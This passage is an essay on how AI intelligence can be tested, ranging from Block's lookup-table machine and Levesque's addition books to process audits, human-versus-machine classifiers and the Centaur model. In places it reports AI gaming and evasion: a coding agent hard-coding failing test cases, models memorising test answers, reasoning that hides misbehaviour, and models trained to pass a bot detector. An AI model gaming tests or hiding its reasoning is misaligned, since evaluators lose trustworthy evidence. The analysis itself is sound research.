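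Book A gives the sum by lookup. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on, twenty levels deep. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and continues until he reaches an entry that contains the answer. He clearly isn't adding. But Book A needs 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so every atom would have to store 10^100 numbers.

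A smaller table would not help. Levesque thought in 2009 that 10^20 entries was about the most anyone could store. If the tester picks the numbers at random, the chance that a table of that size contains the right entry is one in 10^180.

Book B is more like a pamphlet, with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures. Together they amount to the method children learn at school. To add 47, 85 and 69, you add the right-hand column to get 21, write down the 1 and carry the 2. The next column, including the 2, comes to 20, so the total is 201. The same method works for twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque says someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if nobody has told them that the symbols are numbers.

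Book B differs from Book A in more than the size of its table. Levesque describes another method that uses a device with 10^20 stored answers, one for every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person looks up the sum of two numbers, combines it with the next number, and keeps track of what to carry. This is still addition, with each ten-digit number treated as a single digit. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person would just look up the answer in one step. Levesque suggests that we credit people with knowing how to add because we can easily see how their procedure would extend to longer lists. Book A can't be extended this way.

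Levesque argues that once the task is too large for a table, the only way to get the totals is to break the numbers up, work on the parts and combine the results, which is addition. He thinks an unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complex than adding twenty numbers, and so harder to fake. If so, Searle could not memorise a book that let him hold such a conversation without coming to understand Chinese.

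The argument is less secure for Chinese than for sums. A sum has one right answer, and a tester who chooses numbers at random is equally likely to ask for any sum. In conversation many replies are acceptable and people often repeat the same questions, so stored replies and tricks can achieve more. Levesque accepts this for short or restricted conversations, and admits that he can describe only vaguely what a book for Chinese would contain. Searle can also reply that the person with Book B may not know what the symbols mean, which was his complaint about his own case. The example is therefore better evidence that the person has an ability than that he understands what he is doing.

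### How long a test has to be

The same reasoning applies to Block's machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word English sentences, with about a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing the conversations as a tree with only one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's sentences multiply the branches. But on the same estimate, the tree would have 10^105 branches after seven of those sentences, which is more than Levesque's count of the atoms in the universe.

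In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber makes a physical argument of this kind against Block. He estimates how much information anyone could store, and Levesque reports that this limit is well below what Book A would need, even on very weak assumptions. A table that could physically exist would therefore run out of prepared replies during a test of modest length.

The "interactive proof" in Shieber's title is an idea from computer science. A questioner who can't inspect a system asks it a series of unpredictable questions. A system without the ability being tested might get some of them right by luck, but its chance of getting them all right shrinks with every question. The questioner never has a logical guarantee, but the chance of error soon becomes too small to worry about. Shieber thinks a long enough Turing test can give this kind of assurance. The questions must be ones the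 designers could not easily have predicted, so a judge who sticks to small talk learns much less.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, including machines too big for our universe. Similarly, a definition of "triangle" that included some four-sided figures would be wrong even if nobody could draw them. This is a good answer to the strong behavioural view, that intelligence is nothing more than suitable behaviour. It has little force against the modest view, that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, because a tester will never encounter a machine that could not be built.

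Dennett suggested to Block amending the definition to exclude the table. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method whose demands don't grow exponentially with the number of steps. Block points out that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has conceded psychologism. He also thinks the condition is hard to word. If the method only has to postpone exponential growth long enough to finish the test, a compact version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it.

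### Systems that store some of the answers

A system that stores some replies and improvises the rest would not necessarily be too large to build. Block notes that most people in a long test would misread questions, get bored and ramble. A machine that only had to match them might combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's.

Modern language models can't be complete tables. Gilestro compares Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, with its training text, which takes up at least 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. The model is too small to hold a copy of all the text, so it must have compressed it. But he adds that compressing text doesn't amount to understanding it, since ordinary file-compression programs do the same. He also notes that models do memorise particular test questions, rare facts and passages. A high score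 on a familiar test may therefore come partly from stored answers.

People can do this too. A pupil who has memorised model essays may do very well if the examiner sets the expected question, but badly if the examiner changes it slightly. Konigsberg reports that adding a single irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of some language models tested in 2023 by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. We would expect this from a system that relies partly on resemblance to problems it has seen, although irrelevant details can distract pupils too. In both cases, an examiner who suspects memorisation can check by setting new questions, without inspecting inner workings.

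### Konigsberg's charge against AI evaluation

In April 2026, Konigsberg applied Block's point to AI evaluation as a whole. A system might reach a correct answer by breaking the problem into parts and applying a principle to each, recalling a similar problem, exploiting a superficial cue such as the format of a multiple-choice question, or doing something nobody has yet described. Only some of these would count as reasoning, and, as with the strip puzzle, the answer alone doesn't show which one the system used.

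Konigsberg doesn't think that harder or cleaner tests of the same kind will help. He blames a theory of evidence that AI researchers inherited from Turing, under which only behaviour counts in deciding whether a system is intelligent. Researchers therefore report a high score on a test labelled "reasoning" as evidence that the system reasons. He wants them to separate three claims. A score of 90% supports the claim that a system can do certain tasks. To say that it reasons, they need evidence about the process that produces its answers, and to say that it understands, they need further evidence about how the system relates to what the problem means.

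Konigsberg compares the situation to behaviourism in psychology. From about 1913 to the late 1950s, many psychologists refused to explain behaviour by internal processes because nobody could observe them. This left them unable to explain some familiar facts. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and the children called them "wugs". The children had never heard that word, so they must have been applying a rule rather than remembering it.

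Another of his examples is a 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler. They showed people two drawings of objects made of blocks and asked whether they were the same object seen from different angles. The time people took rose steadily with the angle between the drawings, by about a second for every 60 degrees. These times suggest that people were turning one object round in their minds until it matched the other, which researchers could not have inferred from the right and wrong answers alone.

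These examples support a more limited conclusion than Konigsberg draws. Berko, like Shepard and Metzler, learned about internal processes only from behaviour, by asking a well-chosen question or timing the response. The same is true of the experiments with irrelevant sentences. Konigsberg says that the researchers had to go beyond the behavioural framework, but they changed the questions and marked the answers. Someone who accepts the common-interface claim can use all these methods.

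His argument is more effective against testers who use a fixed set of questions and only look at the score. A tester who can keep asking new questions may be able to tell two mechanisms apart, unless they would respond identically to every possible question, as an intelligent agent and a perfect table might. Konigsberg accepts that behavioural evidence is still indispensable and that methods for inspecting AI systems are immature, and he wants researchers to use both behaviour and inspection.

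### What we know about other people besides their behaviour

Konigsberg replies to the parity argument that we never judge people by behaviour alone. When someone says she is in pain, we also know that she has a nervous system and a body that can be injured, that she learned the word "pain" as a child who was sometimes hurt, and that she belongs to a species for which pain has a survival function. This background is evidence that her words report something real, and we lack it when a machine produces the same words.

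Writing about consciousness in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, Babic and Wilson (2026) return to an argument that John Stuart Mill published in 1865. Mill reasoned that other people probably have feelings because they have bodies like his and behave as he does when he feels something. Babic and Wilson point out that similar behaviour supports this conclusion only if it is likely to have a similar cause. If Mill had good reason to think that a hidden puppeteer was moving someone's body, that person's behaviour would no longer be evidence of feelings. Babic and Wilson argue that developers design AI systems to mimic human language, so we can expect human-sounding text whether or not the systems are conscious.

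This fills the gap in Turing's reply to Jefferson, because it lets someone doubt that a machine thinks without becoming a solipsist. It also gives a reason to doubt the parity argument's third premise, that nobody has a good reason to treat the same behaviour as weaker evidence when it comes from a machine.

But this reason is stronger for feelings than for intelligence. Anyone can program a machine that feels no pain to print "I am in pain", but it is much harder to make a machine solve a long series of unfamiliar problems correctly without some ability to solve problems. Even if the text of a solution imitates human writing, imitation doesn't explain why the solution works. Konigsberg's example of pain may therefore exaggerate the difference between people and machines in reasoning.

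Shared biology is also of limited use in human testing. Everyone who sits a calculus examination has a human brain, a childhood and the same evolutionary history, but some of them don't understand calculus, and the examiner has to look at their work to find out who does. Biology and upbringing do support the general assumption that the candidates can think, remember what they have learned and cope with ordinary situations, so the examiner seldom has to test this. A tester who wants to assume the same of a machine needs evidence, and may have to get it from behaviour too.

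### Two replies to the critics

Gilestro argues that an inner difference with no consequences explains nothing. Suppose a critic accepts everything a system does and everything engineers have found inside it, but says it lacks "real" understanding. If the behaviour and the mechanism would be the same with or without that understanding, no observation could show whether it was there. Gilestro compares it to the vital force that people once thought distinguished living things from dead matter. He accepts things we can't observe directly, such as electrons, when they make a difference to what we do observe.

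This is a fair reply to someone who can't say what real understanding would change. It doesn't refute Block, because an engineer could open Block's machine and find the list. The list also explains why the machine gives the replies it does and why it would stop if someone erased part of the tape. A defender of the strong version can still say that a mechanism is irrelevant to intelligence if it never affects behaviour, but Block is arguing against that view, so it can't be used as a premise to refute him.

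The other reply is that critics who require a brain like ours are assuming their conclusion. If only human-like biology can be intelligent, a machine fails before anyone has tested it. Block agrees, and imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, watch their films and write for their journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. One species might reason directly in sentences of its own language, while the other first translates them into a logical code. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians were not intelligent. In his view, some kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply in a list, don't count as intelligent, but intelligent beings don't all have to think in the same way.

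Biologists already credit animals with intelligence even when their brains are very unlike ours. Gilestro, who studies insects, describes an experiment in which bumblebees, which have only about a million neurons, learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching a demonstrator. When tested without the demonstrator, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the farther one they had seen the demonstrator move. The researchers could tell from this behaviour that the bees had learned the aim and not just copied the movements.

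Konigsberg's argument survives this objection because he treats biology as evidence of intelligence, not as a requirement for it. We would know less about a Martian at first than about a human stranger, but after years of trade and shared research the difference would hardly matter. A lack of shared biology is a reason to ask for more evidence from a machine, but not to conclude that no amount could be enough.

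### Weighing behaviour and mechanism together

Gilestro proposes that testers count both kinds of evidence openly. He says people tend to ignore the mechanism when a system impresses them and bring it up when they want to deny that the system is intelligent. He suggests that testers use Bayes' rule to work out how much each new piece of evidence should change their belief. They start with the odds that the system has the ability, then multiply them by how much more likely the evidence is if the system has the ability than if it doesn't.

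Suppose a tester thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that a new machine can really solve a certain kind of problem, and believes that a good test score is ten times as likely if it can. A good score would raise the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. If she had started with odds of 4 to 1 for a human candidate, the same score would have raised them to 40 to 1, or about 98%.

Now suppose that an engineer inspects the machine before the test.

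| What the engineer finds | Odds after inspection | How much the good score multiplies the odds | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 1 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 4 | 71% |
| A general procedure for such problems | 6 to 4 | 10 | 60 to 4 | 94% |
| A stored copy of the test answers | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In the last row, the stored answers make the good score worthless as evidence, because the machine would have got that score with or without the ability. They don't show that the machine lacks the ability either, so the odds that it has the ability stay where they were. This is why the tester can't mark behaviour and mechanism separately and add the two marks.

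Gilestro gives a real example of evidence from inside a machine. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and never showed it a board. They could still work out the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. The model had therefore done more than record which moves tend to follow which. Sceptics can reply that tracking the board is useful for predicting moves and doesn't show that the model understands the game. Other researchers disable parts of a model to see what stops working, or follow how its abilities develop during training. Gilestro warns that this research is young and that experts disagree about its methods.

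Gilestro also has a thought experiment about how much a machine's origins should count. Suppose a present-day language model had arrived on a probe from another solar system, with the same behaviour and internal structure, but nobody knew how it had been made. He thinks many people would be more willing to call it intelligent. He accepts that how a system was made is real evidence, but thinks it should count for less as we learn more about what the system does and how it works.

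The sums will be guesswork unless testers agree on which mechanisms count in favour of intelligence. At the moment they can recognise only fairly clear cases, such as a general method or a list of stored answers. Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, but admits he can't say exactly what this richness is. He also describes a computer that works out how every particle in a person's body will move and makes a robot act accordingly. The robot would behave just like the person, and the computer would do an immense amount of processing. Block thinks the computer still would not be intelligent, but says he has not fully argued for this. Someone who believes that an exact enough simulation of thinking is thinking will disagree.

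## The case for scoring how a task is done as well as the result

A tester can study how a system works without opening it up. In a school mathematics exam, everyone gets the same paper, and the examiner gives marks for the working as well as the answer. Some researchers want to test AI systems in a similar way, keeping a shared interface but also recording the *trajectory*, the sequence of steps a test-taker takes to reach its result. For a grid puzzle, this might include the grids it tried and rejected. Two test-takers with the same answer could then get different marks, although the tester still wouldn't know whether each was a human or a computer.

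### Two negotiators with the same discount

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, begin with two people who each negotiate a good discount for a client. One listens carefully and finds values that both sides share, while the other makes threats. A test that records only the discount gives them the same score, though most clients would want to know which approach their negotiator used. Behavioural scientists use the term equifinality for reaching the same end by different routes.

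Another of their examples is about two AI agents that each repair a faulty program. Both repairs pass all the tests supplied. Agent A has written special cases for the inputs that were failing, and Agent B has found the general fault and fixed it. Cherep and colleagues use this sort of case to define when a score is not enough:

- π is an agent's rule for choosing actions, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.
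- M(π) is its score, which here is 1 if the repaired program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
- φ(π) is the property the tester cares about, such as whether the agent's repairs work on other inputs.
- B(π) is a further measure that the tester takes from the agent's trajectory.

If two policies get the same score M but differ in the property φ, the score does not identify that property. A good behavioural test therefore includes a measure of behaviour, B, that differs whenever φ differs. For code repairs, Cherep and colleagues suggest looking at the size and structure of each edit, since a patch made of special cases tends to look different from a general solution.

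Under this condition, two agents with the same B must be alike in the property that matters, but two agents with different Bs may be alike too. For example, two sound repairs can differ in length. A tester therefore has to know what a difference in the trajectory means before marking an agent down for it.

Cherep and colleagues give a practical reason for recording trajectories, which is that an agent's process is often the best guide to what will happen when conditions change. They separate this from the moral question of whether the end justifies the means. They cite work on simulated robots in which a controller that only switched its motors fully on or fully off scored as well as conventional ones, but could damage the hardware of a physical robot. A crude method can also cope better when conditions change. In another study they cite, a simple rhythmic controller that ignored its sensors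 did about as well as controllers that had learned to use them. When the researchers made the sensors unreliable, the simple controller kept working while the others got much worse.

### Weak, strong and hard equivalence

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity. On this view, the process is what the tester is trying to measure, not just a clue to future results.

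Richardson and colleagues compare systems using terms adapted from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In 1984, Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues rename this second grade "hard" and use "strong" for a new grade between the two, so their "strong" equivalence is less demanding than Pylyshyn's.

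| Grade | What has to match | Two solvers who each plan a bus timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Outputs | They produce the same timetable |
| Strong, as Richardson and colleagues use the word | Seven features of the process, which each system may realise in its own way | They both draft, find clashes, revise, and ask whether short waits matter more than low costs |
| Hard, which Pylyshyn called strong | Algorithm and basic operations | They follow the same procedure step by step |

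They think hard equivalence is too strict a standard for AI. A language model is unlikely to use the same algorithm as a brain, and they see no reason why it should. Block's Martians, whose minds work very differently from ours, would also fail this standard. Weak equivalence is too lenient because it ignores how the outputs were produced. Strong equivalence is a matter of degree, and two systems have it fully when they match on all seven features.

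### Seven features and four probes

The seven features are:

1. **Generative trial and revision.** The solver makes many attempts and revises them when they fail.
2. **Temporal extension.** It comes back to the work on separate occasions, and each pass reworks the last.
3. **Engagement with uncertainty.** It recognises a badly specified problem and doesn't settle on an answer too soon.
4. **Feedback with the medium.** The material it works on, such as a canvas, a proof or a set of data, changes the course of the work.
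5. **Value-laden framing.** It judges for itself which problems are worth solving and which moves look promising.
6. **Social and dialogical accountability.** It has to answer to others, and rethinks the problem when they raise a good objection.
7. **Formative dimension.** The work changes the solver, and so changes how it approaches the next problem.

Richardson and colleagues regard these as parts of a single cycle, which they also find beyond humans. When a honeybee swarm needs a new nest, scouts visit possible sites and dance to recruit other bees. They also signal scouts for rival sites to stop recruiting, and the swarm commits to a site only as evidence builds up.

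To measure the features, they propose a *process audit*, in which people and machines would get the same task and scorers would rate each trajectory using the same rubric. A person's trajectory would be a transcript of thinking aloud, and a machine's would be a record of its steps. They describe four probes for the audit. The simplest is an ill-posed problem, which sounds as if it has a single answer but lacks the information needed to determine one.

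Suppose the tester says that patients survive 97% of operations at Hospital A and 94% at Hospital B, and asks which hospital has the better surgeons. A person thinking aloud starts to say A, then wonders whether B takes more emergencies. She also asks whether "better" should mean that more patients survive or that more recover fully, and says she can't choose without knowing more. She has noticed that information is missing, considered another way to frame the question and held off from a confident answer, which are the three things this probe scores.

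A program given the same question writes that survival depends partly on how ill the patients were, and then concludes that A has the better surgeons. It gets some credit for noticing the missing information but none for withholding judgement. A second program immediately replies that nobody could tell from these figures. The person reached the same conclusion, but the record doesn't show how the program did. It may have understood the problem, or it may give this reply whenever someone asks it to compare two percentages. The tester could check by adding that an ambulance service had sent thousands of similar patients to the two hospitals at random. The figures would then be good evidence for A, but a program with only a stock reply would still refuse to choose.

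The next probe introduces new information partway through. The tester might now supply these figures:

| | Routine operations survived | Emergency operations survived | All operations survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 891 of 900 (99%) | 79 of 100 (79%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
| Hospital B | 597 of 600 (99.5%) | 343 of 400 (86%) | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |

B does better at both kinds of operation. Its overall rate is lower only because it performs four times as many emergency operations. The scorer checks whether the solver changes its approach after seeing this.

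In the third probe, someone challenges the solver's answer, perhaps by insisting that hospital A must be better because fewer of its patients die. The solver should explain why the overall rate is misleading, rather than give in or add text without dealing with the objection. In the last probe, the tester returns to the same or a related problem in a later session, which for a person would be weeks or months afterwards. The tester removes any record of the first session and asks, say, which of two schools teaches better, given their examination results. A solver that has learned from the hospitals should ask which pupils each school admits.

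Richardson and colleagues call their work on the audit theoretical and report no data, so nobody yet knows whether different scorers would agree or whether a high score predicts anything useful. They say existing tests cover parts of three of the probes, but that nobody has used these tests on both people and machines.

The audit might also undervalue skill. Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer could get a higher process score. An experienced doctor who recognises a rash at a glance makes no failed attempts, while a student may try four diagnoses and end up with the wrong one. The doctor made her mistakes and corrected them years ago in training, but an audit of this one case won't record that. This is a good reason to report the process score beside the result rather than adding them together.

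### Nine kinds of AI agent

Richardson and colleagues applied the seven features to nine kinds of AI agent. These range from the prompting methods of 2022 and 2023, which get a model to write out its steps or criticise its own drafts, to coding agents and systems that automate scientific research. The researchers judged whether each kind carries out each feature, only displays it (the output makes the feature seem present when it isn't), or does neither.

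| Feature | Kinds that carry it out | Kinds that only display it | Kinds that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal extension | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Engagement with uncertainty | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Feedback with the medium | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Value-laden framing | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Accountability | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Formative dimension | 0 | 3 | 6 |

No kind of agent shows more than two of the features. A coding agent, for example, tries a repair, reads the error message and tries something else, so it gets credit for trial and feedback. But when a test fails, it changes its plan without changing its understanding of the task. When its instructions are vague, it mostly guesses what the user wants. Systems that automate research can rank hypotheses, but only by criteria someone else has set.

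These are the researchers' own judgements about idealised kinds of system, not audit results. Some depend on strict rules. For example, they say that a model that writes both a criticism and the reply to it is only displaying dialogue. By the same rule, a barrister who prepares for court by arguing against herself is only displaying dialogue, although doing so may well improve her case.

### Equal scores on thirty tasks

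*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people and machines can score equally while doing a task differently. The researchers gave thirty short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to people and to three AI models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They analysed results from 97 people and 150 model runs, all on the same web pages. The scores of people and machines did not differ significantly on 13 of the tasks.

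They then trained a program, called a classifier, to tell the people from the machines. One version used only the scores, and the other used measures of how each test-taker did the task, such as whether it changed its choice after a loss in a gambling game or which digits it forgot from a list. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen machine. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. On the 13 tasks with similar scores, the average AUC was 0.55 from scores alone and 0.88 from the process measures.

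Two of the tests were CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People and machines solved them equally well but clicked on the pictures in different patterns. Some of the difference may come from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness sent the model a screenshot and turned the model's typed reply into a click, while people used a mouse. Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human.

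Rmus and colleagues wanted to tell people from machines, so any reliable difference was enough. Their results don't show that the machines reasoned worse. The classifier might also misclassify a person who solved the puzzles in an unusual way, but that wouldn't mean she was less intelligent. To draw conclusions about ability, a tester needs to know which differences matter. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl suggest in *From Imitation to Insight*, their account of a Cambridge conference on successors to Turing's test, that response times and patterns of error could help to show whether a model reasoned, retrieved an answer or guessed.

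The distinction between process and result is less sharp with measures like these, because a record of which digits someone forgets is also a result, with more detail than a total score.

### Centaur and the reworded questions

A model can even match people's individual choices closely without responding to the same things people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments. The data included 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

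Centaur also did well on new tasks. One was a familiar experiment retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads away from such a theory and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about the model and about treating its fit to human choices as a sign of shared mechanisms.

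Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tried another kind of new task. They took thirty short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few letters or words so that the meaning changed a great deal. They then asked people and models to rate both versions. In these examples, a negative number means that the act is wrong:

| Original and reworded act | People's average ratings | GPT-4o-mini's average ratings |
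|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Closed a lift door before an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito could get in | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Broke / took a wounded fighter's hand to gain information | −2.30 / −1.16 | −3.94 / −2.59 |

The model's ratings of the beard and the lift hardly changed. Its ratings did change about as much as people's when "broke" became "took", so it was not insensitive to all changes in wording. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but Schröder and colleagues report notable differences from people for Centaur too. Richardson and colleagues cite another study in which Centaur often still matched people's choices after researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading. That is hard to explain if Centaur had been using the instructions as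 people do.

Rmus, who also worked on Centaur, compared it with the 2025 models on three tasks that could be put into text. A classifier based on process measures classified 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, compared with at most 20% for each of the other models. Centaur had therefore learned some of how people do these tasks, as well as what they choose.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

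In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the network further to state the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers.

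Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three left out distance. A comparison system with direct access to the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities produced the right law every time, so a suitable system could pass the test.

Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello, the board game from the previous section, where a model's internal activity reveals the positions of the pieces. They took models that could already predict Othello moves and trained them to reconstruct the whole board. The models often got the board wrong while still getting the legal moves right. They had apparently learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, but not necessarily the whole position.

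Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found one reason for the failure with orbits. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. When they used ordinary numbers and made the training more robust, the same type of network learned one of two methods, depending on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity closely matched the dimensions of the planet's elliptical path, which the astronomer Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits. With only two, it closely matched the gravitational force, as in Newton's theory.

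The network with the longer record fitted curves and made more accurate predictions, so a tester who looked only at the score would have preferred it. Liu and colleagues value the other network more because they expect a model of the underlying law to carry over to unfamiliar situations, though they call this speculation. Their evidence about the two methods is also limited, because finding a quantity in a network's internal activity does not prove that the network uses it.

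Kepler could predict orbits without knowing about gravity. He had no theory that also applied to other problems, but nobody thinks he lacked intelligence. Likewise, these experiments show what a network can't do, but they don't settle whether it is intelligent.

A good result can hide a similar gap in people. Richardson and colleagues describe an experiment in secondary-school mathematics in which some students had unrestricted use of an AI tool. They solved more practice problems than students who never had the tool, but scored 17% lower than them once it was taken away. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order. A version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the lower scores.

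Most of this evidence supports testing more widely, but not necessarily scoring how a task is done. The reworded scenarios, the force problem and the mathematics test all revealed differences through results on a new task, so someone who thinks only results should count can accept all three. Rmus and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for also recording the steps, because their process measures distinguished people from machines on the same tasks where the scores did not.

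### When a solver explains itself

A trajectory may include the solver's own account of what it is doing. The process audit uses transcripts of people thinking aloud, and many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. The earlier comparison of o3 with people on grid puzzles also relied partly on rules the solvers wrote down.

Richardson and colleagues summarise several studies in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect the computation that produced its answer. They add that this mismatch can be worse in larger models than in smaller ones. Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem, but it may still leave out something that influenced the answer. Rewarding a model for good-looking steps may also teach it to hide misbehaviour from its written reasoning rather than stop misbehaving.

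People misreport their reasons too, as Chater and Myers noted. A manager may prefer a candidate because of his accent and sincerely believe she chose him for his experience. The person who thought aloud about the hospitals may have distrusted the question at once and found her reasons later. Because people share this flaw, it doesn't justify rejecting only machines as test-takers, but it is a reason not to give marks for an explanation just because it sounds thoughtful.

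A tester can check whether the explanation is accurate. If a program's stated reason for choosing Hospital B is the emergency figures, the tester can swap those figures between the hospitals and ask again. If the program still chooses B and gives the same reason, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The manager's employer could run a similar test by asking her to choose between two equally experienced candidates with different accents.

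### Carrying out a process or only displaying it

The same method helps distinguish a system that carries out a process from one that only displays it, which the audit depends on. A transcript alone can't settle this, because a program might choose its answer first and then write two rejected drafts to go with it. If the drafts were real attempts, their results should affect what the program does next. The tester can therefore interrupt, report that the first draft has in fact worked, and see whether the program changes course. Testers can often tell the two cases apart from behaviour, as long as they can intervene and the system does not behave differently because it is being tested.

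Rmus and colleagues show how easily a system can learn to reproduce the process measures used to recognise people. They trained models directly on these measures, then used classifiers to judge the models' sessions.

| What the classifier examined | Average share of sessions it took for human |
|---|---|
| The measures used in training | 66% |
| Other measures of the same task | 39% |
| A different task | 20% |

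The largest model reached 90.5% on the measures used in training. A tester who publishes a fixed list of process measures should therefore expect models to learn them, and will need new tasks to find out how well that learning transfers. The low figure for different tasks shows that human-like behaviour on one task was poor evidence of human-like behaviour on another. It doesn't prove that the models were only imitating human behaviour, since people also learn methods that they can't transfer.

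Even with intervention, scoring the trajectory doesn't remove Block's objection. A large enough table of stored replies could include false starts, doubts and a suitable response to every interruption, though it would have to be larger than a table that only had to produce the right result.

Richardson and colleagues don't always rely on behaviour. They say that an agent which reads notes from an earlier session only displays temporal extension, because the earlier work is preserved in the notes and not in the agent. Yet their examples of temporal extension in animals include trails built up over time, which are also records outside the animal. Scientists depend on notebooks too, but a person who loses her notes still has her memory, while an agent that loses its files may lose nearly everything it kept from the earlier session.

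They justify the rule by saying that experience should change how a solver approaches a new problem, not just give it more old answers to look up. But a tester could check for that without taking the notes away. An agent that reads its notes on the hospitals and then asks which pupils each school admits has done more than repeat an old answer. A scorer who gives it no credit because its memory is in a file is still judging the implementation.

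## Whether one interface gives people and machines an equal chance

A tester who takes away an agent's files may unintentionally be testing its memory, so whether to allow notes is also a question of fairness. *Ability* is what a test-taker can do, and *performance* is what it does on one occasion with the materials it has. A historian who leaves her reading glasses at home may fail a written history exam even though she knows the subject. To give equal access, a test has to remove obstacles of this kind.

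### What an interface can hide or supply

An unfamiliar format can hide an ability, as it did when o3 had to solve grid puzzles from pictures. A heavy memory load can hide one too. If an examiner reads out twenty numbers and asks for the total, a candidate who adds well may fail because she forgot the sixth number. Missing instructions have a similar effect. People in psychology experiments usually get an explanation and some practice rounds, but a program given only the question may fail because it misunderstood the task.

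An interface can also supply part of the ability being tested, through tools, notes or hints that the tester may not notice. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes Clever Hans, a German horse who answered sums by tapping a hoof. He could do this even when his trainer was away, and a study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for a slight change of expression and stopping when he saw it, so the questioner's face was an unintended part of the interface.

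Pfungst found this out by removing one thing at a time and repeating the test. The same method works for a calculator or a set of notes, but it only shows how much the help raises the score, not whether the help is fair.

### What examiners change for people

Examiners regularly have to judge how to change a test's interface without changing the construct, the ability it measures. A blind candidate may get a history paper in Braille, with extra time because Braille usually takes longer to read than print, so that the exam still measures knowledge of history. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that giving a deaf person a written test and a blind person an oral one may be the only way to measure the same ability in both. They also describe Kate Allatt, who blinked to spell out words, and Scott Routley, who answered yes-or-no questions by forming mental images that showed up on brain scans.

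Whether a change to a test is fair depends on the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. Extra time is reasonable in a history exam but would defeat the purpose of a typing-speed test. Reading the questions aloud is harmless in a mathematics exam but would invalidate a reading test.

Offering the same help to candidates who don't seem to need it can also be useful. A Braille paper would not help most sighted people, but if extra time raised everyone's marks, the examiner would have to ask whether speed should count.

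### Finding an interface for a stranger

An examiner knows why a blind candidate needs Braille, but may not know what the equivalent would be for an unfamiliar machine. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo require only that the interface neither add nor hide information about the task. One way to make this precise is to require a bijection, a reversible one-to-one translation that loses no information. But countless interfaces meet this condition, and some suit a given test-taker much better than others.

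Their solution is to try different interfaces and keep the best result:

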